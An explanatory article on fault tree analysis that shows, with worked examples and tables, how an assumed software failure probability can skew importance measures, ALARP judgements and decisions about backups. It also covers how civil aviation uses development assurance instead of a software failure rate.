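# Software failure rates in fault trees: how an assumed figure can distort safety priorities

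## Fault trees, software failures and safety cases

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a system could fail in a particular dangerous way and how likely that failure is. Engineers first used it in 1961 to study a missile launch control system, and it has since spread to power plants, aircraft and data centres. Ruijters and Stoelinga (2015), who surveyed more than 150 papers on the method in *Fault tree analysis*, note that manufacturers and employers also use it to show that they meet legal requirements. In nuclear and space work, fault trees are used for most of the calculations in a larger model, the probabilistic safety assessment, which follows sequences of events from a first disturbance to an accident.

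A fault tree calculation needs a number for every basic failure. Pumps and relays usually have some record of past breakdowns, but software often doesn't, so the analyst enters a conventional value to let the calculation proceed. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that such a value can draw money, weight and power to the wrong part of a system. Industries disagree on a remedy. According to Daniels and Tudor, IEC 61508-3, the software part of a general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts statistical estimates of software reliability, while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, rejects them.

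### A tree with three leaves

For example, suppose a steel tank holds gas under pressure and the supply occasionally surges. When this happens, a computer program is meant to close the inlet, and if it fails, a relief valve vents the gas. The analyst wants to know how likely the tank is to burst during a surge. The analyst puts this burst, called the top event, at the head of the diagram and works backwards to its causes.

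The tank can burst because both protections fail, or because a crack has weakened the wall so much that it gives way even when they work. Either cause is enough, so an OR gate joins them to the top event. Both protections fail only if the program leaves the inlet open and the valve sticks shut, so an AND gate joins those two failures. The analysis stops there, with three leaves: software, valve and wall.

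How far down an analyst should develop a fault tree depends partly on the available data. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) advises analysts to stop at the highest level for which they have failure data, on the maxim "too much detail, too much uncertainty". It lists software errors among the faults that a tree may contain, along with hardware failures and human mistakes, but stresses that a tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. A tree that omits software faults can therefore follow the handbook's rules, though it may be wrong.

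A cut set is any combination of leaves that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any leaf would make it insufficient. The tank's tree has two minimal cut sets, one containing the software and valve leaves and the other containing only the wall leaf. A minimal cut set with a single leaf deserves close scrutiny because nothing else has to fail for the top event to occur. Large trees can have more than a million minimal cut sets, and the programs that solve them commonly discard any whose probability falls below a cutoff such as 10⁻¹². If an analyst assigns the software leaf a low enough probability, the program may therefore discard every cut set that includes it before anyone reads the results.

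For the arithmetic, suppose that during a surge the program fails once in 1,000 times, the valve once in 50, and the wall three times in 100,000 (all three figures are invented). If the program and the valve fail independently of each other, the probability that both fail is the product:

P(software and valve) = 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002

The probability of the top event is then roughly the sum over the minimal cut sets:

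P(top event) ≈ 0.00002 + 0.00003 = 0.00005, or one burst in 20,000 surges.

The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts surges in which both cut sets occur. Here the overlap is 0.00002 × 0.00003, or six in ten billion, which is negligible. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, shows that the sum is always an upper bound for ordinary trees, so the error is on the cautious side. Stamatelatos and colleagues say the sum is accurate to within 10% when every leaf has a probability below 0.1, and they accept a few larger values if most are small.

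### Rates and probabilities on demand

The figures for the tank are probabilities of failure on demand, meaning the chance that something fails when a surge requires it to work. Equipment that runs all the time, such as a cooling pump, is more naturally measured by its number of failures per hour. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) also mentions targets set over total exposure, as when regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the entire life of all aircraft of one type.

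Converting a failure rate into a probability requires a length of time. For a constant rate λ and a period t, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while λt is small. The Space Shuttle data that Stamatelatos and colleagues reprint show how much this matters. The figure 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ appears in several entries for a burst disk, a small part that gives way under excess pressure. For "fails to burst", the analysts multiplied the figure by one. For an external leak, they treated it as a rate per hour and multiplied it by 217.5 hours, which gives a probability of 0.0055, more than two hundred times as high.

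Calculations for standby equipment must also account for failures that go unnoticed until the next test, such as a jammed relief valve. If inspectors test the valve every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. The probability that the valve is in a failed state at any given moment is therefore about ½λT, where λ is its failure rate per hour.

This is also why an analyst can't put two rates under an AND gate and multiply them. The units already give it away, since failures per hour times failures per hour makes failures per hour squared, which is not the frequency of anything. Jahanian sets out the correct reasoning. A pair of devices fails at the moment when the second one breaks while the first is already down. So the frequency of the pair is the failure frequency of one times the probability that the other has already failed, plus the same product the other way round:

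w(pair) = w₁q₂ + w₂q₁

where w is a frequency per hour and q a probability of being in a failed state. In Jahanian's worked example two identical valves each have a failure rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and undergo a test once a year. Each is in a failed state about 0.66% of the time, and the pair fails about 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Multiplying the two rates would have given 2.25 × 10⁻¹², a number nearly nine thousand times smaller, and an analyst who took it for a frequency would have thought the pair very safe indeed.

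### Where the numbers come from

Fault trees developed around machinery. In the older plants that Martyn Thomas described in a 2017 lecture at Gresham College, the common causes of failure were physical, such as pipes that corroded until they fractured and valves that stuck. Such failures happen to many similar parts in many places, so engineers can calculate a failure rate by counting them and dividing by the hours of use. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the possible sources of failure data, starting with records of the same component on real missions and ending with standard reliability handbooks. The usual calculation treats the failure rate as constant, which assumes that early testing has removed the defective parts and that the rest are not yet wearing out, so the remaining failures occur at random.

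Hardware figures are less certain than this may suggest. The burst disk entries list no recorded failures and no recorded exposure. The Shuttle's analysts built their data set from expert opinion as well as history, and gave the burst disk figure an uncertainty factor of 15. Still, there is an agreed way to improve such a figure, by counting failures as operating experience accumulates.

Software does not wear out. When a program does the wrong thing, the cause is a mistake in its specification or code that has been there from the start. Engineers call this a systematic failure, which recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Several assumptions of hardware analysis therefore don't hold for software. Analysts using the ½λT formula assume that a valve was sound after its last test and may have broken since, but a program has not changed since its last test. Replacing a broken valve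 with a new one of the same type restores the protection, but a new copy of the program contains the same mistake.

Software mistakes undermine duplication most. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, and independently, both fail together once in a million. Two computers running the same program on the same inputs will meet the same mistake together, so if it makes one fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail once in 1,000. This is a common cause failure, in which several components fail through one shared cause. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, describe software components as particularly susceptible to it. Hardware can also fail this way, since one manufacturing defect can disable a whole batch of valves, but for software the shared mistake is the normal case.

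The usual checks on software do not yield a failure rate either. Rushby and colleagues point out that failure concerns what a program does over many runs, while assurance consists largely of examining requirements, specifications and code. Such examination can find mistakes and give good reason to think that few remain, but it does not directly show how often the program will fail.

### Safety cases and ALARP

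A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Condition 23 of a British nuclear site licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects it to demonstrate that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), according to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its October 2025 guide for inspectors. Applicants for a British spaceflight licence also make their ALARP demonstration in the safety case, under *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*.

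ALARP gets its meaning from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner of a hazard must keep reducing the risk until the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. The law sets no figure for gross disproportion. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, a former head of HSE suggested factors by which costs might exceed benefits: up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public, and about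 ten for higher risks to the public.

In November 2025 a British government taskforce on nuclear regulation called for the safety case to become again "a document for duty-holders' use, not a paper exercise" (quoted in NEI Magazine). Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects a taskforce recommendation on the gross disproportion test to matter well outside the nuclear industry. In its March 2026 reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), the government promised an expert panel on how regulators and industry should interpret tolerable risk. ONR has since published revised guidance on safety cases, and the government expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

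Fault trees help people choose what to improve. Analysts use importance measures to rank the leaves by their contribution to the probability of the top event, and typically find that 10% to 20% of the leaves account for most of it. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend spending more on those leaves and less on the ones that contribute little. They report that some users have cut the resources they spend by as much as 40% with no rise in the calculated probability. This is a real saving if the figures are right, but wrong figures could lead users to stop maintaining a part that matters.

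An ALARP argument can use the fault tree to calculate the risk to be weighed against the cost of a safety measure, as the likelihood of an accident multiplied by the harm in money. Suppose that the tank meets one surge a year and that a burst would do £200 million of harm. A better relief valve, one that sticks half as often, reduces the yearly probability of a burst by 0.00001, which is worth £2,000 a year, or £60,000 over thirty years without discounting. At a disproportion factor of ten, the owner would have to fit the valve if it cost up to £600,000. But the valve matters only in surges where the program has failed, so its value is proportional to the assumed probability of software failure. If that figure were one failure in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the spending limit would drop to £6,000.

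No British regulator would settle the matter on that sum alone. HSE decides most cases by asking whether the owner follows recognised good practice, and uses formal cost-benefit analysis mainly for high hazards and novel technology. ONR treats the ALARP judgement as primarily qualitative and tells its inspectors not to accept a cost-benefit analysis on its own. When operators do use one, ONR wants them to test how uncertain inputs affect the result. The software figure is one such input, and analysts handle it in four ways.

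Some analysts enter no figure for software failure and rely instead on development assurance, which is confidence based on how rigorously people specified, built and checked the program. Some enter a probability of 1, assuming that the program will fail when the system needs it. Others measure the figure from large numbers of test runs or from failures in service. Others enter a conventional value that the parties agreed in advance without measuring it on the program in question.

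## How one assumed figure changes the total and the ranking

The tank's fault tree has the same structure as the one Ashmore uses to show how a software figure can mislead. Component A is software, like the tank's program. Component B is its mechanical backup, like the relief valve. Component C is a physical part whose failure alone causes the top event, like the wall.

Ashmore gives B a failure rate of 10⁻² and C one of 10⁻⁵, without units. Since an analyst can't multiply two rates under an AND gate, it is simplest to read the values as probabilities of failure on the same demand. If a, b and c are those probabilities for A, B and C, and the three fail independently, the probability T of the top event is

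T ≈ ab + c = 0.01a + 0.00001

As with the tank, the sum is slightly too high, here by no more than about one part in 100,000.

### Five values for the same program

Ashmore starts with a software figure of 10⁻³¹, which he calls "implausibly low" but gives as an example of a common practice. A program used once every second since the Big Bang would have faced about 4 × 10¹⁷ demands, so no record of use could support such a figure. With a = 10⁻³¹, C accounts for almost all of T, and anyone trying to reduce the risk will begin with C.

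Ashmore then supposes that the analyst can justify only 10⁻² for the software. T becomes eleven times as high, and the joint failure of A and B accounts for most of it, so the analyst's attention moves to those two components. The equipment is the same in both calculations. The table adds three more values, including a = 1, which means the program always fails.

| Software figure a | Top event T | Share from A and B together | Share from C |
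|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | practically 0 | practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9% | 91% |
| 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% | 50% |
| 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 91% | 9% |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 99.9% | 0.1% |

At the top of the table, the total T rises by only 10% as the software figure grows by 27 orders of magnitude, from 10⁻³¹ to 10⁻⁴. Over the next two orders of magnitude, T rises tenfold. An assumed figure therefore doesn't have to be as absurd as 10⁻³¹ to distort the results. A plausible-looking 10⁻⁵ would give almost the same total and the same ranking, with A and B contributing 1%, and a reviewer would be much less likely to question it.

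Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, suggest how such a reviewer should think. They write about spacecraft and about components in general, but their reasoning also applies to software. Anyone who enters a small failure probability is claiming an engineering accomplishment and has to show the work that achieved it. They would be sceptical of extremely low probabilities and presume that the uncertainty is large.

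### The crossover value

The ranking changes where the two contributions are equal, that is, where ab = c. The software figure at that point is the crossover value:

a* = c / b = 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻² = 10⁻³

The pair contributes more than C to the total T only if the assumed figure, a, is above the crossover, a*, of one failure in 1,000 demands. The pair's share of T is a / (a + a*), so it is ten elevenths when a is ten times a* and one eleventh when a is a tenth of a*.

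An analyst can calculate a* from b and c alone, before anyone estimates how often the software fails. Analysts then only have to agree on whether the program fails more or less often than once in 1,000 demands. They don't need to choose between once in 2,000 and once in 200,000, because C leads at both rates. Any error in b or c also shifts the crossover, so an estimated failure rate close to a* does little to establish the ranking.

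In the tank's tree, the crossover is 0.00003 / 0.02, or 0.0015. The invented software figure of 0.001 is just below it, so the wall contributed 60% of the bursts and the two protections 40%. If the program had failed twice in 1,000 surges instead of once, the protections would have contributed more than the wall.

A more reliable backup raises the crossover. If B failed once in 1,000 demands, the software could fail once in 100 before the pair overtook C. If b were below c, the crossover would exceed 1, and no software figure could put the pair first. Improving C lowers the crossover, which makes the ranking more dependent on the software figure. Suppose an owner trusts a low software figure and spends the budget on making C ten times more reliable. The crossover drops from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. If the program really fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair contributed half the risk before the change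 and contributes ten times as much as C after it.

Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses the importance of the leaves fell into groups that differed by orders of magnitude, so the order generally did not depend on how precise the data were. This is a fair defence of using a pump failure rate that may be wrong by a factor of three, but a poor one of using an assumed software figure. Ashmore mentions in a footnote that analysts also commonly give software an extremely high failure rate, and the range from 10⁻³¹ to 1 covers 31 orders of magnitude, enough to cross any gap between groups.

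### Measuring importance

Anyone can see which contribution is largest in a tree with three leaves, but analysts rely on importance measures when a tree has thousands. Different measures respond quite differently to an assumed figure.

The definitions are easiest to follow in a form that Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, use at the Finnish nuclear regulator. Take one leaf with failure probability X and hold all the others fixed. The top-event probability is then a straight line in X:

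T = sX + r

Here sX collects the minimal cut sets that contain the leaf, and r collects the rest. For the software leaf in Ashmore's tree, X is a, s is b and r is c. Three common measures follow:

- Fussell-Vesely importance = sX / (sX + r), the share of T that comes from cut sets containing the leaf.
- Birnbaum importance = s, the change in T per unit change in the leaf's probability.
- Risk achievement worth = (s + r) / (sX + r), the factor by which T rises if the leaf is certain to fail.

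The software and the backup appear in the same cut set, so each has a Fussell-Vesely importance equal to the pair's share in the table above. The other importance measures give the two components different values.

| Software figure a | Birnbaum: A | Birnbaum: B | Achievement worth: A | Achievement worth: B | Achievement worth: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³¹ | 0.01 | 10⁻³¹ | 1,001 | 1 | 100,000 |
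| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 910 | 10 | 90,909 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 0.001 | 501 | 51 | 50,000 |
| 10⁻² | 0.01 | 0.01 | 91 | 91 | 9,091 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The Birnbaum importance of the software is 0.01 in every row because it equals b, the chance that the backup fails when the software does. Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, explain the measure as the probability that a component is critical, meaning that the other components are in a state where the system works if this one works and fails if this one fails. Whether the backup and C are in that state does not depend on how often the software fails, so the analyst's assumed figure for the software does not affect its Birnbaum importance.

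Risk achievement worth is nearly as steady while a is small. Even an analyst who enters 10⁻³¹ can see in the same printout that the top event would be a thousand times more likely if the software were certain to fail. An analyst who reads only the Fussell-Vesely column will miss this evidence that the software matters. At a = 1, the software's risk achievement worth drops to 1, its lowest possible value, because the calculation already assumes that the software fails.

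In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) proposed risk achievement worth for deciding which features most need to stay reliable, through maintenance and similar work, and risk reduction worth for choosing improvements. Risk reduction worth compares T with what it would be if the feature never failed. Expressed as a ratio, it is 1 / (1 − the Fussell-Vesely importance), so it depends on the assumed figure in the same way. For the software, it is 1 when a is 10⁻³¹, because making the program perfect would not noticeably reduce T, and 11 when a is 10⁻².

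A non-software example from Borgonovo and Smith shows the difference between the two kinds of measure. A system has two identical lines, each with a pump and a valve, and needs only one of them to work. Over 24 hours, a pump fails with probability 0.069 and a valve with probability 0.047. Pumps and valves have the same risk achievement worth, 8.84, because losing either one disables its line. But a pump's Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.61 and a valve's is 0.41, because pumps fail more often. If an analyst entered a much lower figure for the valves, their Fussell-Vesely importance would fall almost in proportion, although a broken valve would still disable its line.

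Analysts should not rely on Birnbaum importance alone because, as Stamatelatos and colleagues point out, it takes no account of how probable the failure is. C's Birnbaum importance is almost 1 in every row, a hundred times that of the software. Yet if the program fails once in 100 demands, making it ten times more reliable reduces T ten times as much as doing the same for C, because the program is so much more likely to fail.

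Laitonen and Niemelä propose plotting each leaf's Birnbaum importance against its failure probability, so that the product of the two gives the leaf's contribution to the risk. They argue for this partly because the relative measures can give odd results when a system changes. In their example, a single line has a pump, a valve and a pipe, and fails with probability 0.0101. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel lowers that probability to 0.0000211. The pipe is the same as before, but its Fussell-Vesely importance rises from 0.1% to 47% and its risk achievement worth from 99 to 47,400, while its Birnbaum importance stays at 1. Later in the example, making the second pump ten times more reliable moves the valve beside it from the low-risk class to the high-risk class under one plausible set of limits, although the valve itself has not changed.

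On such a plot, the height of Ashmore's software is fixed at 0.01, but its horizontal position is the unknown figure a. An honest analyst would therefore have to draw it as a horizontal line, with the crossover value marked, instead of the single point that the conventional figure gives.

Sensitivity analysis can also mislead. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that if small changes in the leaves cause large changes in the result, the result may not be useful when the inputs are rough estimates. They add that a component to which the result is very sensitive may be a good candidate for improvement. But the effect of a small change depends on the starting figure. Doubling the software figure raises T by 91% if the figure was 10⁻², by 9% if it was 10⁻⁴, and by an undetectable amount if it was 10⁻³¹. An analyst who starts with the lowest figure and doubles it will conclude that the software figure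 doesn't matter.

### A backup that looks worthless

The most serious distortion affects B, a component whose own figure is correct. B's Birnbaum importance is a, the probability of the software failure that would make B necessary. If the analyst assumes that the software practically never fails, B is practically never needed in the calculation. Its Fussell-Vesely importance is then close to zero and its risk achievement worth is 1, so removing B altogether would not change the calculated risk.

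Suppose someone removes B, or stops testing it. The calculated T stays at 10⁻⁵, but if the program really fails once in 100 demands, T rises from 0.00011 to 0.01001, which is 91 times as high. Youngblood (1998), in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases*, explains why a low importance value is no evidence that the safety case can do without B. Every importance measure is calculated as if all the other components in the model perform as the analyst has assumed. A low value for B therefore means only that B adds little as long as the software is as good as the figure entered for it. Youngblood would accept importance measures for fine adjustment, once engineers have chosen by other means enough components to keep the plant safe, and only if the resources spent on each component match the reliability credited to it in the model. An assumed 10⁻³¹ fails the second condition, since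 no amount of testing or review could match it.

Real classification schemes can turn on such values. In 2000 American nuclear regulators were considering whether to sort plant components by importance and adjust the special requirements on each class. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), reported that some applications rated a component "high" if any of the following held:

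- its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeded 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeded 2
- its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeded 0.1
- its risk achievement worth exceeded 100.

Plant operators apply such limits to large plant models, but the limits can also be tried on Ashmore's tree. The software rates "high" on at least one criterion for every value of a in the table. The backup, B, rates "high" only once the software figure rises slightly above 10⁻⁵. This is a hundred times below the crossover value, so B keeps its "high" rating over a wide range of software figures, but not at 10⁻³¹.

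At the other extreme, with a = 1, C's risk achievement worth is 99.9 and its Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.001, so C just misses a "high" rating even though its failure alone causes the top event. Laitonen and Niemelä mention that some programs use a shortcut to calculate risk achievement worth, which would give C a value of 100.9 and a "high" rating.

The result also depends on how Fussell-Vesely importance is defined. Borgonovo and Smith define it as the probability that a component has failed, given that the system has. In Ashmore's tree with a = 10⁻³¹, this gives B an importance of 1% instead of practically zero. The 1% only reflects failures of B that happen to coincide with failures of C. B fails on one demand in 100, so it has also failed in one in 100 of the cases where C causes the top event.

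The committee warned that a risk model with gaps, such as incomplete treatment of fires, human performance or operation at low power, "will distort the importance measures". A missing software leaf has the same effect. If the analyst leaves A out of the tree as though it could not fail, the cut set of A and B disappears, leaving B in no cut set.

### What the mistake costs

Suppose the owner can afford to make either B or C ten times more reliable, but not both, and each improvement costs the same. The owner picks the improvement that gives the larger calculated reduction in T.

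If the analyst assumes that the software practically never fails, the calculated reduction in T is 90% from improving C and zero from improving B, so the owner improves C. But if the program really fails once in 100 demands, T was 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ before the change, and improving C lowers it by only 9 × 10⁻⁶, or 8%. Improving B would have lowered it by 9 × 10⁻⁵, or 82%.

Now suppose the analyst assumes that the program always fails (a = 1), when it really fails once in 10,000 demands. The calculated reductions are 90% for B and 0.1% for C, but the true reductions are 8% and 82%.

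| Assumed a | True a | Improvement | Calculated cut in T | True cut in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³¹ | 10⁻² | C, tenfold | 90% | 8% |
| 10⁻³¹ | 10⁻² | B, tenfold | 0% | 82% |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | C, tenfold | 0.1% | 82% |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | B, tenfold | 90% | 8% |

The true results swap exactly, because 10⁻² is ten times the crossover value and 10⁻⁴ is a tenth of it. So a pessimistic software figure can misdirect money as badly as an optimistic one. This bears out Ashmore's footnote, although he did not work through the case.

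The two mistakes are equally bad in percentage terms, but only the optimistic one makes the owner underestimate the risk. The owner then believes that T is 10⁻⁶ when it is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. After the pessimistic mistake, the owner believes that T is 10⁻³ when it is about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times lower. Choosing the wrong component also forgoes ten times as much risk reduction in the optimistic case (8.1 × 10⁻⁵ per demand against 8.1 × 10⁻⁶), but only because the true software figure is higher there, so there was more risk to remove.

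If there is one demand a year and the top event causes £200 million of harm, as assumed for the tank, a tenfold improvement to C is worth £1,800 a year whatever the software figure, because it always reduces the probability of the top event by 9 × 10⁻⁶. The value of a tenfold improvement to B is proportional to a, as it was for the tank's relief valve. If a is assumed to be practically nil, the calculated value is nothing and the owner would refuse to pay for the improvement, but its true value is £18,000 a year if a is really 10⁻². If a is assumed to be 1, the calculated value is £1.8 million a year, but the true value is £180 a year if a is really 10⁻⁴.

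An owner who compares each measure's cost with its benefit in pounds will therefore value C correctly even if the software figure is badly wrong, but will misjudge B. An owner who compares percentages will misjudge both. With either method, the pessimistic assumption could on paper justify a very expensive backup that prevents almost nothing, or make the owner give up a sound design because the calculated risk looks intolerable. Ashmore concedes that engineers are unlikely to choose improvements by arithmetic alone, which should reduce both mistakes in practice.

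### Software with no backup

All these results depend on B. Remove it, so that the software leaf sits directly under the OR gate with C, and the top-event probability becomes

T ≈ a + c

Without the backup, the software's Birnbaum importance rises from 0.01 to about 1, and the crossover value is c, or 10⁻⁵. The program has to be a hundred times more reliable than before to rank below C. With a = 10⁻⁴, the software now contributes 91% of the risk, compared with 9% for the pair when there was a backup.

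The AND gate had limited the effect of errors in the software figure on the total. If the analyst assumes that a is practically zero when it is really 10⁻², the true T is 11 times the calculated value with the backup and about 1,000 times without it. Without the backup, a tenfold improvement to C then removes less than 0.1% of the risk.

Under an AND gate, the pessimistic assumption, a = 1, still gives a usable answer, which is the risk that remains if the system relies entirely on the backup. Directly under an OR gate, the same assumption makes the top event certain (T = 1). Changing C then has no effect on T, so the calculation can no longer help the owner choose between designs.

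### When a software failure also defeats the backup

Multiplying a by b is correct only if the backup is no more likely to fail when the software has failed than at any other time. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the general rule for an AND gate:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

They warn that the probability of both A and B failing may be significantly greater than the product of their separate probabilities. In the extreme case, where B fails whenever A does, that probability equals P(A), so the backup provides no protection.

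A mechanical backup can't contain the same bug as the program, but a single cause can still make both fail. In the tank, one engineer may have underestimated how fast the pressure rises in a surge, and colleagues may have used that estimate both to specify the program and to size the relief valve. Or the program may fail in a way that closes another valve on the relief line. In either case, the program and the backup fail in the same surge.

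Let g be the fraction of software failures that also defeat the backup. In the remaining fraction, 1 − g, the backup fails only with its ordinary probability b. The probability that both fail is then

P(A and B) = a(g + (1 − g)b)

With g = 0 this is the old product ab, and with g = 1 it is a, the same as for software directly under the OR gate. The quantity g does for two unlike components what a beta factor does for duplicates. The crossover value becomes

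a* = c / (g + (1 − g)b)

| Shared fraction g | Chance that B fails when A has failed | Crossover value a* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.05 | 0.060 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2 | 0.208 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Most of the fall in the crossover happens while g is still small. If one software failure in 20 also defeats the backup, the crossover falls to about a sixth of its former value. A program that fails once in 2,000 demands is comfortably below the crossover if the failures are independent, and well above it if g is 0.05. Because b is already small, even a small g can exceed it, and then most of the joint failures come from the shared cause and the backup's own reliability has little effect.

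The analyst now has to find g as well as a, and g may be harder to find. Testing the program on its own can't supply it, because that doesn't exercise the backup. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that when data for beta factors are lacking, analysts often enter a deliberately high value, check whether it noticeably changes the top event's probability, and look for a better value only if it does. In this example it would, because with a = 10⁻⁴, raising g from 0 to 1 increases T from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

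Shared failures also change which improvements are most worth making. Suppose a = 10⁻² and g = 0.05, so that T is about 6 × 10⁻⁴. Making the software ten times more reliable cuts T by 89%. Reducing the shared fraction tenfold cuts it by 74%, and one way to do this is to have separate teams estimate the surge for the program and for the valve. Making the backup ten times more reliable cuts T by only 14%, because the better backup still fails in every shared case. An analyst who had the right software figure but assumed independence would have calculated an 82% cut from improving either the software or the backup, and might well have chosen the backup because a better valve is easier to buy than a better program.

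## The case for giving software no figure

Civil aviation engineers don't enter a failure rate for software in their fault trees, which avoids entering a wrong one. They use the trees to calculate how often hardware fails at random, and rely on development assurance to find design mistakes before an aircraft enters service. The leaf for a flight control computer would include the failure rate of its circuits but not of the program that runs on them.

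Supporters of giving software no figure accept that it can fail. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the usual ways of calculating a software failure rate don't deserve confidence. They quote a warning from DO-178C that developing software to a given assurance level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". An analyst therefore can't convert the level into a number and use it like a hardware rate. The standard also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from a program's structure or from how quickly testers find defects, because such methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

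Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, discusses a version of this wording that adds "at the level required for this purpose". One possible reading, which he finds uncomfortable, is that engineers could measure the reliability of software but don't because they know the result would fall far short of the target. The target for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. If an analyst entered 10⁻⁵ per hour for a program directly under an OR gate, the calculated risk would be ten thousand times the target, however reliable the program was.

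### What the calculation covers

The one-in-a-billion target comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, giving 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

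The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, gives this history in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current edition of advisory circular AC 25.1309. The circular describes one acceptable way to comply with the FAA's rule on airliner systems. The FAA intends the probability limits only for "statistically controllable" causes of failure, so supporters of the blank leaf can fairly say that the limits were never a target for software. But the British started from accidents caused by aircraft systems in general, so a software mistake that destroys an aircraft still counts towards the original 10⁻⁷.

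The circular defines an error as a mistake by developers, flight crew or maintenance staff, and a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. Errors may cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures. Under its instructions, the calculation uses hardware failure rates. But the probability limits apply to failure conditions, which the FAA defines as events that failures or errors can cause, so the safety requirement covers software even though the calculation does not.

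### From severity to assurance level

Development assurance takes the place of a failure rate for software. The FAA explains that engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but that a complex one may have too many states to test or even list. For complex systems it accepts development assurance instead, and expects more rigour where a malfunction could do more harm.

Engineers begin by listing the aircraft's functions and asking what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. They give every resulting failure condition a severity class, which determines both the probability limit for the hardware calculation and the starting level for development assurance.

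| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest accepted probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | D |
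| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

The developers next examine the architecture. Suppose that an engine's thrust reverser would destroy the aircraft if it opened in flight. If one program can open it alone, that program needs level A. If a second, independently developed program also has to release a lock, an error in just one of them can no longer open the reverser. ARP4754, the industry's standard for aircraft development, then allows the developers to build one program to level A and the other to level B or C, or both to level B.

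Jama Software's *ARP4761A Introduction for Engineers and Managers* places this step in the preliminary system safety assessment, where engineers test a proposed design against the hazards and allocate assurance levels. ARP4761A is the current edition of the industry's safety assessment standard. According to Jama Software, engineers in the final assessment combine quantitative fault trees with the results of common cause analysis to show that catastrophic failures stay below their limits. Software therefore affects the design through its assurance level, and the probabilities come from the fault tree.

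Finally, the software developers do the work that DO-178C prescribes for the level. At level C, for example, their tests must execute every statement in the program. At level A, the developers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. DO-178C is not compulsory. The European regulator's counterpart guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), allows a manufacturer to use another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety. Because neither method has a failure rate, the regulator has to judge that equivalence from the methods and the evidence.

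None of these software decisions uses a probability. But allowing two level B programs to replace one level A program makes sense only if the two are unlikely to contain the same mistake. This is a judgement about the shared fraction g, made without giving it a value.

### Omitted or set to zero

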